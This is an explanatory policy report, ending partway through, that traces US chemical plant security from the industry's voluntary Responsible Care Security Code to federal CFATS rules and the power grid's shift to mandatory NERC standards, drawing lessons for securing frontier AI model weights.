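# From Voluntary to Mandatory Security Rules: US Chemical Plants, the US Power Grid and Frontier AI

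## Voluntary codes, mandatory standards and why firms may underinvest in security

Private firms own most of the infrastructure that the United States depends on, and for decades the federal government left them to secure much of it. The chemical and electricity industries moved away from that arrangement at almost the same time. Chemical makers wrote their own security code after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and binding federal rules followed in 2007. Electric utilities ran the grid under voluntary reliability rules from 1968 until a 2005 law made such rules enforceable. The chemical rules have since lapsed, while the grid rules remain in force. Both histories now come up in the debate over how to secure the companies that build the most capable AI models. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND,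 includes both industries among its cases.

Many people live with the risk. About 45,000 US facilities made, used or stored hazardous chemicals in 2023, and more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a site with high-risk chemicals, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The North American grid serves nearly 400 million people.

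A handful of organisations turn up throughout:

- The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran the federal chemical security rules, in their last years through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
- The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversees accident planning at plants with large stocks of hazardous chemicals. It also had the lead on chemical security before DHS took over, as GAO noted in 2004.
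- The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates electricity transmission between states and approves the grid's reliability standards.
- The North American Electric Reliability Council, since 2007 Corporation (NERC), is the industry body that writes those standards.
- The American Chemistry Council (ACC) is the trade association of large US chemical makers and owns Responsible Care, the industry's safety and environmental programme, in the United States.

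### Kinds of rules

A voluntary code is a set of security or reliability rules that no law enforces. In 2006, GAO found that some chemical industry associations only offered their members guidelines, while others required every member to assess its plants' weak points, fix them and have a third party confirm the work. A company that ignores such requirements can lose its membership, but they don't apply to companies that never joined. ACC members owned or ran about 1,000 of the plants that had to file accident plans with the EPA, or 7 per cent of the total, according to GAO in 2004.

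A mandatory standard has legal force, backed by inspection and penalties. The power grid shows that little else needs to change when voluntary standards become mandatory, since the same industry body, NERC, wrote the rules before and after. On 1 April 2005 a set of 90 NERC standards took effect, and NERC expected utilities to comply "as a matter of good utility practice". Two years later FERC approved 83 NERC standards, and from 18 June 2007 a utility that broke one faced sanctions, according to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4*. Auditors could then check compliance as a legal requirement, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day, according to FERC.

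Rules also differ in how much choice they leave the firm. A prescriptive standard fixes the means, such as a fence of a certain height, while a performance standard fixes the result, such as keeping intruders away from the chemicals, and lets the firm choose the means. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that holds dangerous chemicals for research. A fence around an open campus would make little sense, and locks and access checks on the building would do more. *Homeland Security and the Private Sector* (Orszag, 2003), an economist's testimony to the 9/11 Commission, uses the example of a sports arena. A performance rule would require the arena's ventilation to contain a given biological attack within a set time, whatever equipment the owner bought, and an inspector could test whether it did.

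Under a flexible rule, inspectors have to judge whether the firm's chosen means are good enough, and they may disagree. Small firms may also lack the staff to write a security plan. A prescriptive rule is easier to follow and enforce, and it fits best where the firms it covers run similar equipment. Many regimes mix the two approaches. The federal chemical rules, known as CFATS, applied only to high-risk sites and held them to performance standards.

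A sunset is a date on which a law's authority ends unless Congress renews it. The chemical rules ended this way in July 2023. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. States can add stricter requirements to a federal standard unless it preempts them. A preemptive standard may also set the most that firms have to do, so a firm that dislikes strict state rules can have a reason to support one.

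### A short chronology

- November 1965: a power failure that started in Ontario cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States.
- June 1968: NERC came into being in the wake of that blackout, by NERC's own history.
- December 1984: methyl isocyanate escaped from the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Plant Security* (2005) opens with the accident.
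- 1998: draft bills in Congress already contained a mandatory regime for the grid, as First and Faugust (2025), in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, point out.
- 2002: the ACC adopted the Responsible Care Security Code and required its members to follow it.
- August 2003: NERC's voluntary cybersecurity standard, Urgent Action 1200, took effect. On 14 August the largest blackout in the grid's history hit about 50 million people.
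- August 2005: the Energy Policy Act added Section 215 to the Federal Power Act, the provision that makes grid standards enforceable.
- 2007: DHS set up CFATS. In June, fines for breaking grid reliability standards became possible.
- 2008: FERC approved the first mandatory security standards for the grid, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards.
- July 2023: the legal authority for CFATS expired.

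### Why a firm may spend too little

The economic case for binding rules starts with the fact that a disaster can cost society more than it costs the firm. Farmer (2004), in a Congressional Budget Office paper, divided the costs of an attack on a chemical plant between the owner and others. The owner bears the damage to the plant, the harm to its workers and the lost business. Neighbours bear deaths and injuries, and other firms may lose a supplier. Economists call these costs to outsiders negative externalities, and they can make up nearly all of the total. Orszag observed in his testimony that if thieves take chemicals from a badly guarded site and set off a bomb in a distant city, the site itself may suffer very little.

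In a hypothetical example of the problem, a security measure costs a firm $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a disaster at its plant by one percentage point. A disaster would cost the firm $50 million and society as a whole, including the firm, $1 billion.

- The firm saves 0.01 × $50 million = $0.5 million a year on average. After paying for the measure it is $1.5 million a year worse off.
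- Society saves 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million a year. After the cost of the measure it is $8 million a year better off.

A manager who considers only the firm's finances will reject the measure. That is the right financial decision for the firm, because it would break even only if its own loss in a disaster were $200 million.

Making the firm pay the full $1 billion afterwards doesn't solve the problem if the firm is worth $50 million, because bankruptcy caps what the owners can lose. Orszag pointed out that once an attack is bad enough to bankrupt the firm, its owners have no financial reason to care how much worse it gets. Owners who hope for a government rescue, such as the one airlines received after September 2001, have even less incentive to invest in security.

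The weakest part of this calculation is the one percentage point, because nobody can measure how much a given fence lowers the chance of a terrorist attack. Orszag conceded that it is hard to see how anyone could quantify the expected losses. There was also little direct evidence of underspending. Farmer reported that the few data available showed relatively little extra private spending on security since 2001, which is consistent with the theory but equally consistent with firms already spending enough. Firms can even spend too much. If visible guards at one plant only divert attackers to another, each plant hires more guards and the country is no safer.

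Free riding, or gaining from other firms' spending without sharing the cost, is a separate problem that would exist even if outsiders were never hurt. If ACC members spend heavily on security and the public comes to trust chemical makers in general, a non-member enjoys the same trust without the expense and can undercut the members on price. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, treats the reliability of a shared system as a public good subject to the same problem. Where reliability depends on everyone's total effort, each participant is tempted to leave the work to the others.

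Varian also describes weakest-link systems, whose reliability depends on whoever makes the least effort. The standard example is the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Scotland. The bomb was in a bag that had started its journey on another airline and transferred to Pan Am without being inspected again. Heal, Kunreuther and Orszag (2002) used the case in *Interdependent Security* to show why an airline might not buy a scanner. The scanner costs the same whatever other airlines do, but it protects less if their unscreened bags keep coming aboard.

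They also describe an imaginary company with two divisions, in which a catastrophe at either one ruins both. In an illustrative case, each unprotected plant has a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, ruin costs each division $100 million, and protection costs $18 million per plant and removes that plant's own risk entirely.

- If the other division has protected its plant, protecting yours cuts the chance of ruin from 20 per cent to zero. That is worth $20 million, so you pay.
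- If the other division has not, protecting yours cuts the chance of ruin from 36 per cent to 20 per cent. That is worth $16 million, so you don't.

If both divisions pay for protection, or if neither does, neither can gain by changing its decision alone. Yet each expects to lose $36 million when neither pays, twice the $18 million each spends when both do. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in a longer paper also called *Interdependent Security*, showed that identical firms face these two equilibria across a wide range of costs and risks. They also found that in some situations the incentive to protect shrinks towards zero as the number of unprotected firms grows. In the example above, protection is worth less than $3 million to a division with nine unprotected neighbours.

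Voluntary action is more likely to work in this version of the problem than in the first, since every firm would prefer that all of them pay for security. A promise they can all believe might be enough, and one large firm that invests first may lead the rest to follow. Heal and colleagues thought a trade association could bring this about, provided it had a way to deal with outsiders. The airlines' association could, for instance, forbid its members to accept transferred bags from any airline that ignored its rules. Utilities on a shared grid can't cut each other off so easily. Rick Sergel, who headed NERC when its standards became enforceable, said that voluntary guidelines had worked "to a point" but that the industry was "no stronger than its weakest link" (ElectricNet, 2007).

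The reasons therefore carry different weight in the two industries. For chemicals, harm to outsiders matters most. Farmer expected an attack on a plant to do little harm to the national economy, because buyers could find almost every chemical elsewhere, but people downwind could die. For electricity, he expected the costs of an attack to be small, since utilities already planned for equipment failures and could recover the expense through the rates that regulators approved. But utilities could not protect themselves from each other. Mitch and colleagues make the same distinction between the two sectors.

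### The case for voluntary rules

None of this proves that a government rule would do better. A regulator has to know what to require, and most people who know how a chemical plant or a control room works are employed in one. NERC drafted its voluntary policies with a small staff and what POWER's *Mandatory reliability rules are coming. Are you ready to comply?* called "legions of volunteers" from the industry. Expertise is a better argument for letting industry draft the rules than for leaving them unenforced, though it also lets firms write rules they already meet.

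A stronger argument is that governments are slow to update their rules. Mitch and colleagues cite an outside review which found that DHS had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites in more than a decade. Orszag favoured government intervention but thought it most likely to go wrong in innovative and fast-changing markets. He quoted the economist Alfred Marshall's 1907 remark that a government could print a good edition of Shakespeare but could not have got the plays written.

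A uniform rule can also waste money because it ignores differences between sites. At a remote plant where a disaster would cost society $100 million, the $2 million measure from the earlier example would save only $1 million a year, so forcing the plant to buy it would waste $1 million. Enforcement also costs money, and a firm that has met the legal minimum has little reason to exceed it. Performance standards reduce these problems but do not eliminate them. Heal and colleagues preferred to have the government set a performance standard and insurers send private inspectors to check compliance. They reported encouraging results from trials with chemical plants in Delaware and Pennsylvania.

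A final concern is that firms can comply with security rules without being secure. A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that firms under rigid rules may treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume that a completed list means a secure site. Such a firm could be worse off than one that knows it is exposed. Voluntary schemes can have the same problem. The payment-card industry runs its own security standard, and researchers found that some of its approved scanning tools missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses still received certificates.

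### Model weights and RAND's security levels

AI developers face a problem similar to that of chemical plants, because a stolen model can do damage far from the company that lost it. Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and whoever copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explained why thieves would want them. Developers spend enormous sums on computing power, data and research to produce weights; the reported training cost was $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy costs far less, and the thief escapes the developer's restrictions and monitoring. A state could save itself years of work and gain capabilities that affect national security, including cyberattack. RAND therefore graded defences by the attackers they would probably stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop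 amateurs, and SL2 should stop most opportunistic attempts by professional hackers. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders such as a disgruntled employee. SL4 should stop most routine operations by the leading state hacking groups, and SL5 could plausibly stop most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. The levels are a non-binding benchmark, and each includes all the measures of those below it. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to reach with existing technology and expected that developers would need help from the national security agencies to reach it. A first detailed set of requirements for SL5, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in May 2026.

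## The chemical industry's own security code after 11 September 2001

Chemical makers had a voluntary safety programme, Responsible Care, long before they had a security code. It began in Canada, where the industry's trade association made it compulsory for members after the Bhopal disaster, as von Knebel recounts in *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, a case study for people who work on AI standards. Members of the ACC, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, ratified a US version in October 1989.

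The industry needed to repair its reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 per cent, according to King and Lenox's 2000 study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. A well-run company could do little about this alone. When Dow's Canadian arm surveyed people around its plants, those within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, while those further away judged it by their opinion of chemical companies in general. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, noted that US associations have imposed them on their members only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks unsafe.

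Every member had to adopt Responsible Care, which consisted of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. None of them set a target. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste, and King and Lenox pointed out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish each other.

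### Whether Responsible Care changed behaviour

King and Lenox could test the programme because US factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the EPA since 1987. They collected the 1987 to 1996 reports of 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.

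Big plants emit more than small ones and some products are dirtier to make than others. For each segment of the industry in each year, King and Lenox therefore estimated the emissions to expect from a plant of a given size:

E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

Here s is the plant's size in number of employees, and E* is its expected emissions. They scored each plant on the gap between its actual emissions and E*, so a plant with a positive score was dirtier than its peers. They then averaged the scores of each firm's plants, giving more weight to larger plants, and compared how fast members and non-members improved.

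Responsible Care members started out dirtier than comparable non-members, and after 1990 they improved more slowly. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. They fell faster after Responsible Care began, but only because non-members sped up their improvement.

The claim that members did worse is less certain than the claim that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though that test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. Still, none of the tests showed that joining made a firm improve faster.

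King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties, which let a dirty firm join for the good name and then do little. They contrasted this with the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, which twice passed its findings about a plant to the federal regulator. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that the research had helped to reform Responsible Care, and that the more successful programmes often have third parties check compliance. Even outside checks may not be enough. Von Knebel quotes a 2019 study that found "no statistically discernible effect of third-party certification on facility emissions", though he describes the overall evidence on safety as mixed.

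These results are about emissions, and a company that handles its waste badly may still have good security. They matter here mainly because the same association later had to get its members to follow a security code. If anything, a firm that shirks on security is harder to catch than one that shirks on emissions, because no public register lists which chemical plants have working cameras. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries because the public data do not exist.

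When the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, reported on this research in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie of the ACC replied that the organization had replaced its old codes and added "a new mandatory security program with third-party verification".

### From ranking sites to fixing them

The ACC first responded to the attacks of September 2001 by publishing site security guidelines with two other trade associations in October. Plant managers could use as much of the guidelines as they liked. ISHN's *Chemical companies to boost security* (2002) reported that by February 2002 the ACC had decided to make security programmes compulsory for members. The ACC adopted the Responsible Care Security Code on 5 June.

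The American Chemistry Council's *Implementation Guide for Responsible Care Security Code of Management Practices* (2002) lists 13 practices, including commitment from senior managers, staff training, cybersecurity and threat reporting. For a plant manager, most of the work was in four steps.

First, the company ranked its sites. It scored each hazardous process from 1 to 4 on how easy an attack would be, how much harm it would do and how attractive the target was, then added the three scores. A site's score was that of its highest-scoring process. This score determined the site's tier, with Tier 1 for the riskiest sites and Tier 4 for those where an attack should not hurt anyone outside the fence. In von Knebel's worked example, a plant that scores 9 out of a possible 12 is in Tier 2.

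The company then assessed each site's weak points. It could use a method from Sandia National Laboratories, a government laboratory, or the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an engineering body, or its own method if the Center judged it equivalent. A team would list the dangerous materials on site, work through possible attacks and look for measures to stop or limit each one. The ACC advised teams to also consider neighbouring sites, since an intruder might enter through an unsecured gate next door. Tier 4 sites needed only a shorter assessment.

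Companies then had to make security improvements. These could be barriers and cameras, but also a safer chemical or a different production process. The ACC required measures "commensurate with risks" and left the choice to the company. The code set a procedure and a timetable, but it was looser than a performance standard because it specified neither the means nor the level of protection that a site had to reach.

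The fourth step was a check by an outsider, which only the top three tiers needed.

| Tier | Assessment due | Improvements due | Outside check due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 December 2002 | 31 December 2003 | 31 March 2004 |
| 2 | 30 June 2003 | 30 June 2004 | 30 September 2004 |
| 3 | 31 December 2003 | 31 December 2004 | 31 March 2005 |
| 4 | 31 December 2003 | 31 December 2004 | None |

(The guide prints the first date for outside checks as 31 March 2003, nine months before the improvements were due. Its own rule allows three months after that deadline, which gives March 2004.)

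The riskiest sites had less than seven months from the code's adoption to finish their assessments, and companies had to put all 13 practices in place by 30 June 2005.

### What the verifiers checked

Verifiers checked whether the company had installed the physical measures it had chosen, but they did not have to judge whether those measures were adequate. The American Chemistry Council said explicitly that it did not expect verifiers to work out for themselves what protection a site needed.

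If a company decided that a chlorine tank needed a camera when it actually needed a guarded barrier, a verifier who saw the camera could still confirm that the company had kept its commitment. The code did not require a second assessment of whether the tank needed a barrier.

The check had other limits. It happened once per site, and measures that a company added later needed no verification. It did not cover cybersecurity or changes to chemical processes, which companies audited themselves. The company also picked the verifier, who could be a local firefighter, a police officer, an insurance auditor or a security consultant. The verifier did not have to sign anything, and the company recorded who had come, when, and what they had broadly concluded.

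The ACC kept the check narrow because few outsiders can judge a change to a chemical process, and a company may not want them to see it. Almost anyone can confirm that a fence exists, so a narrow check also let local firefighters take part and learn about the plant they might have to enter in an emergency. The ACC encouraged companies to bring verifiers in early and ask for their suggestions, but it gave the verifiers no say in the decision.

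From 2004, broader audits examined companies' whole Responsible Care management systems, including their security programmes and whether they had corrected known problems. This came closer to testing whether a company managed security well. But companies still chose their own auditors, and the auditors saw only a sample of plants. A company with more than 40 sites had to have at least eight of them audited.

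### What happened to members that failed

GAO's *Homeland Security* (2003) concluded that the ACC had no enforcement mechanism to make members comply. Companies had to submit progress reports, but the ACC did not verify them. ACC officials told GAO that, as of April 2002, they had never expelled a company for failing to follow Responsible Care. The security code did not exist until two months later, so this record is better evidence about the older codes. In 2003 the ACC tightened its rules, making failure to obtain outside certification on time grounds for removal. Von Knebel observes that a lack of expulsions could mean either that the programme cannot enforce its rules or that everyone complies.

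GAO reported no expulsions from the ACC, but another trade association, the National Association of Chemical Distributors, did expel members. It hired one auditing firm to inspect every member every three years, instead of letting each company choose its own auditor. By the time of GAO's *Homeland Security* (2006), the association had 253 member companies and had expelled 20 others for breaking its rules or failing the inspection. Those rules covered health, safety and the environment as well as security, so the 20 did not necessarily have poor security.

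### The sites outside the code

Even perfect compliance would have left most hazardous sites untouched. Of the roughly 15,000 facilities that had to file accident plans under the Clean Air Act's risk management rules, ACC members ran only about 1,000, or 7 per cent. (The ACC's 135 members had about 2,000 facilities in all by 2006, but not every one held enough of the listed chemicals to need a plan.)

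An EPA official told GAO that the largest stocks of the most dangerous chemicals were at sites that use chemicals rather than make them, so ACC members may not have held most of the danger even though they made most of the country's chemicals by volume. Farm suppliers and related businesses ran 31 per cent of the industrial processes covered by the rules, while water and sewage works and chemical manufacturers each ran 18 per cent.

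At 123 of the sites, a worst-case release of toxic gas could reach an area where more than a million people lived. The population figure overstates the likely toll because it includes everyone in a circle around the plant, and a real cloud would drift over only part of that circle. But it is based on the failure of a single tank or pipe, and attackers might breach several.

The ACC tried to spread its code. The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members run about 300 mostly small and medium-sized plants, required members to follow it from December 2002. In October 2005 the association replaced Responsible Care with its own programme, which still required security assessments. The Fertilizer Institute recommended a similar code but did not require it. Industry officials worried that smaller companies outside the ACC were doing less.

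### What GAO could and could not find out

GAO reported in 2003 that the extent of security preparedness at chemical plants was unknown. No federal agency was tracking what plants had done. The Justice Department had visited 11 plants, mostly before September 2001, and EPA staff had made informal visits to about 30.

For its own visits, GAO picked 27 high-risk plants and gave the list to the ACC, which found eight willing to host one. GAO went to six of these and to one more that it had approached itself. The ACC plants were on schedule, and many had added fences, cameras, guards and vehicle checks without waiting for their assessments to finish. These findings were encouraging, but the plants were not a random sample, and those that volunteered for a visit from federal auditors were probably better prepared than those that declined.

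GAO cited several media accounts from this period of reporters and environmental activists reaching chemical tanks and the computer centres that control production. It took these as a reason to doubt security at some plants. But GAO did not name the plants or say whether they belonged to ACC members, so the accounts can't show how well the code was working. They may also be unrepresentative, because getting in makes a better story than being turned away. They do show that some plants with dangerous chemicals were easy to enter, which the public would not have learned from the plants' self-assessments.

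By February 2004, all 120 of the ACC's top-tier sites and 372 sites in the next tier had completed their assessments, according to ACC figures cited in *Homeland Security* (Stephenson, 2004), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee. Stephenson called this commendable but said it did not provide "a high level of assurance" that plants were better protected. Nobody outside the companies had checked the quality of the assessments, and about 14,000 sites under the risk management rules belonged to owners outside the ACC. The EPA and DHS had already said that voluntary efforts were not enough, and bills to require security measures were before Congress.

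The ACC's figures showed further progress when GAO reviewed the subject again in 2006. All members had completed their physical security assessments, and almost all had had their improvements verified. Executives at 95 per cent of member companies had affirmed having a security management system. Members had spent an estimated $2 billion on security since September 2001, or about $1 million for each of their 2,000 facilities.

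The ACC supplied all these figures, which measure effort. GAO could not say how many companies across the wider industry took part in voluntary schemes, because DHS had never made an estimate. Companies also did not know how much security was enough, and several associations asked the government for guidance on this four years after the ACC had told its members to take measures in proportion to their risks.

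Workers gave a less favourable account. A 2004 survey by a chemical workers' union covered 189 sites subject to the risk management rules. Only 38 per cent of respondents thought their company had prepared effectively to respond to a terrorist attack, and 28 per cent said that no employee at their site had received training for one since September 2001. The union had its own interests in the results, and not all the sites were ACC plants, but the survey is one of the few pieces of evidence from the period that did not come from managers.

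### The ACC's case for the code

The best argument for the code is how early it took effect. By early 2004, nearly 500 ACC sites had been through a security assessment that no federal law explicitly required of chemical plants in general. By comparison, DHS teams had visited 38 chemical sites by June 2005. If the ACC had waited for Congress, its members might not have done much of this work until years later.

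Government agencies also gave the code some recognition. The Coast Guard, which enforces security rules at ports, accepted it as an alternative way for waterfront plants to meet those rules. The American Chemistry Council's *Security Code* (2024), a one-page summary of the ACC's case, calls it a model that local, state and federal governments recognise. The summary also cites DHS's recognition of the code as a "Qualified Anti-Terrorism Technology" under the SAFETY Act, a 2002 law that limits companies' legal liability for approved anti-terrorism products and services.

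That status gives companies a financial reason to follow the code, which a voluntary scheme needs. It may also weaken their incentive to protect their plants, because a company that expects to pay less in damages after an attack has less to lose from poor security. The benefit to the public therefore depends on whether the code makes plants safer.

The ACC says its members have spent more than $27 billion on security since 2001, including more than $2 billion in 2023. This total does not measure what the voluntary code achieved, because high-risk plants also had to obey binding federal rules for about 16 of those years, and the ACC does not separate spending because of the code from spending because of the law.

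The ACC revised the code in 2021 and cut the 13 practices to ten. One of the ten addresses the main gap in the original by requiring members to verify that their security systems are effective. The verifiers of 2002 only confirmed that equipment was in place. But a company can verify effectiveness through "testing, auditing, third-party review, or other means", so the outside check that the ACC once presented as the answer to its critics is now one option among several. Members still need outside certification of their wider Responsible Care management system.

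## The fight in Congress over chemical plant security, 2001–2006

In 2002 Congress passed two laws on the security of sites that hold dangerous chemicals. One required drinking-water utilities to assess their weak points, and the other required ports, and the chemical plants along them, to write and carry out security plans. Chemical plants elsewhere were not covered by a federal security law until October 2006. In April 2005 GAO found that only about one-sixth of the 15,000 sites with large stocks of hazardous chemicals had to follow any federal rules against terrorism.

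No attack on an American chemical plant prompted the debate in Congress. Criminals had tried at least twice in the late 1990s to cause a release, once at a propane storage site and once at a gas refinery. As late as December 2006, the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* described the near-term risk of deaths from such an attack as low compared with the risk from accidents. But Whitman, Honoré and colleagues (2021), a group of former officials that includes a head of the EPA from this period, cite a 2004 White House projection that a major attack would kill 17,500 people.

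Because the danger was so large and so unlikely, it was easy to agree that something had to be done and then argue for years about the details. By March 2003 the administration, leading senators of both parties and the ACC all said they wanted a law. They disagreed about whether the government should be able to make a plant switch to safer chemicals or processes, whether the EPA or DHS should be the regulator, and whether states could set stricter rules than the federal ones.

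### Senator Corzine's bill

Jon Corzine, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, introduced the Chemical Security Act (S. 1602) on 31 October 2001, seven weeks after the September 11 attacks. He had a local reason for the bill, because a worst-case release at any one of eight New Jersey plants could threaten more than a million people, as he told the Senate (Corzine 2003, *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions*).

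Under the bill, the EPA would pick "high priority" sites from the 15,000 and write rules for them. Each site would then have 12 months to assess its weak points and 18 months to produce a plan. According to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Chemical Security Act of 2002* (2002), the plan had to cover "safer design and maintenance", which included guards, fences, containment equipment, buffer zones and safer technology, all to the extent practicable, taking cost into account. The EPA would review every plan and could order changes. ACC members could submit their existing assessments early for approval, but belonging to a voluntary programme would not exempt anyone from the law.

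The committee approved the bill by 19 votes to 0 on 25 July 2002. EHS Today's *Senate Committee Approves Chemical Safety Bill* (2002) presented the vote as a good sign for passage by the full Senate, but support for the bill was weaker than the vote suggested. James Inhofe, a Republican from Oklahoma, explained in the committee's report that he had voted yes expecting major improvements. His objections included the treatment of farm businesses, the handling of sensitive information and the role of the new homeland security department.

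By early September, the ACC, the American Petroleum Institute, the US Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups had signed a letter against the bill. They objected that it would "splinter security responsibility" away from DHS and give the EPA extensive new powers, as the Center for Effective Government's *Chemical Security Heats Up* (2002) reported. The Washington Post backed federal standards in its editorial *Seeking Chemical Safety* and expected Corzine to offer his plan as an amendment to the bill that created DHS. The DHS bill became law that November and let the department recommend security measures to chemical plants but not require them. The full Senate did not vote on Corzine's bill before the session ended, according to Government Executive's *Senator reintroduces chemical plant security bill* (2003).

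### The EPA's plan to act without Congress

The EPA had meanwhile considered regulating plant security under the Clean Air Act. The Act puts a "general duty" on every site that handles extremely hazardous chemicals to prevent accidental releases and limit their effects. It defines an accidental release as an unanticipated emission, which arguably includes one caused by a bombing. On that reading, the EPA could have added security to the accident plans that 15,000 sites already had to file.

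Accounts of why the plan was dropped differ in emphasis. Whitman and colleagues write that the White House budget office declined to support it and the administration did not let it go forward. Whitman told the Center for Public Integrity that the White House thought legislation would work better. Her security adviser, Bob Bostock, said the agency expected the industry to sue and worried more about years of delay than about losing. Thomas Dunne of the EPA put more weight on the law itself. He testified at a June 2005 hearing that stretching "accidental releases" to cover terrorism would have left the agency with a "significant legal vulnerability" (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Is the Federal Government Doing Enough to Secure Chemical Facilities*, 2005).

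Each witness had a reason for their account. Whitman and Bostock were by then urging later administrations to use the same power, while Dunne spoke for the administration that had given it up. The accounts are compatible, though, since a White House that already preferred legislation would have been reluctant to fight a long lawsuit.

The EPA's public position changed quickly in the autumn of 2002. At the start of September the trade press reported that the agency opposed Corzine's bill and would propose its own rule within two weeks, but no rule came. On 2 October Whitman published a homeland security strategy that relied on cooperation with trade associations. *EPA's Lax Chemical Security Plan* (2002), by the environmental group NRDC, called the chemical part "a complete failure".

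Four days later the *Washington Post* printed a letter from Whitman and Tom Ridge, who ran the White House Office of Homeland Security and soon became the first secretary of DHS. They praised the companies that had acted, but wrote that "voluntary efforts alone are not sufficient". They said all 15,000 sites must be required to assess their weak points and then reduce them.

That demand was broader than the law Congress eventually passed. But the letter took no position on safer technology, the choice of regulator or state law, and the administration sent Congress no bill. Three months later Corzine complained that the administration had "not yet engaged the Congress on this issue". According to Susan Collins, the Maine Republican who took up the subject in 2005, Whitman said that opposition in Congress and lukewarm support from the administration had killed the legislation she and Ridge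 were preparing.

### The Republican alternative and the choice of regulator

Corzine reintroduced his bill, now S. 157, on 14 January 2003 with two small clarifications. By then the Republicans controlled the Senate and Inhofe chaired the committee that had to consider it. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Chemical industry endorses government plant security reports* (2003), Republican drafts gave oversight and inspection to DHS, and the ACC was urging Congress to pass a national law. By June Inhofe's bill, S. 994, was competing with Corzine's, but neither became law. Both would have required sites to assess their weak points and carry out security plans. Schierow (2003) explained to Congress in *Chemical Facility Security* that the bills differed over which sites and chemicals to cover, what the plans had to contain and how companies would answer to the government.

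Corzine's case for the EPA was that a plant can reduce its risk both by improving security, which makes an attack less likely to succeed, and by reducing its chemical hazards, which makes a successful attack less deadly. DHS knew about security and the EPA about chemical hazards. The EPA also had working relationships with the plants through its accident programme. Government Executive's *Bush not doing enough to protect chemical plants, critics contend* (2003) pointed out that DHS was still setting itself up and lacked the money and staff to inspect plants.

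DHS officials later told GAO that the EPA was a safety agency with no expertise in chemical industry security. They had also left the EPA out of their plant visits, because owners would strongly oppose the presence of an agency that regulated them in other ways. EPA officials replied that DHS was not using the EPA's inspectors and emergency coordinators around the country, who knew the plants.

Owners who objected to EPA security inspections could reasonably fear a second penalty, because an inspector who came to look at a fence might also notice a leaking valve. People living nearby would have benefited from the discovery of such leaks.

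President Bush chose the lead agency for chemical security before Congress did. His July 2002 strategy had given the role to the EPA, but EPA Administrator Whitman asked for the agency to be relieved of it because the EPA had the responsibility without the authority. A presidential directive gave the role to DHS in December 2003. By June 2005 the EPA's witness agreed that DHS should keep the role.

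### The dispute over safer chemicals

Inherently safer technology reduces the hazard itself. A water works might disinfect with liquid bleach instead of chlorine gas, or a factory might cut its on-site supply of a toxic chemical from thirty days' worth to two. Guards and fences make an attack less likely to succeed, but if a plant has no chlorine gas, even a successful attack can't release any.

Carol Andress of Environmental Defense, a campaign group, told senators in July 2005 that many water works, sewage works and refineries had already switched to safer chemicals or processes. Similar sites had not, so she wanted the law to require a switch wherever feasible. Glenn Erwin of the steelworkers' union asked for a compulsory review of such options and federal money for research.

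Industry witnesses had several objections, which the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Act of 2006* (2006) records:

- Cutting stocks at one site could move the danger to another.
- Chemical processes vary so much that no single prescription would fit them.
- DHS lacked the expertise to regulate chemical processes.
- Some plants, particularly manufacturers, would face massive costs.
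- The fertiliser industry feared a ban or restrictions on basic nitrogen fertilisers.

Several witnesses also argued that safer technology was a safety matter and did not belong in a security law. John Chamberlain of Shell opposed any mandate to use it that was "pursued under the guise of security".

That last argument is the weakest, because the chemical does the same harm whether a valve fails or somebody blows it open. Beth Turner of DuPont, who also opposed a mandate, conceded that safer technology had "an important role to play in security". The argument about moving the danger is stronger, because the factory with two days' supply needs a delivery every other day, and each delivery passes through towns. But this is a reason to compare the options plant by plant, as a compulsory review would, so it counts more against a power to order the switch than against a review.

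Richard Falkenrath, a former White House homeland security official, wanted mandatory standards, criminal penalties and the option of putting a plant out of business, but he advised against letting the government order a company to change chemicals. He preferred incentives, arguing that if the riskiest sites faced the strictest rules, an owner could gain by making the site less dangerous.

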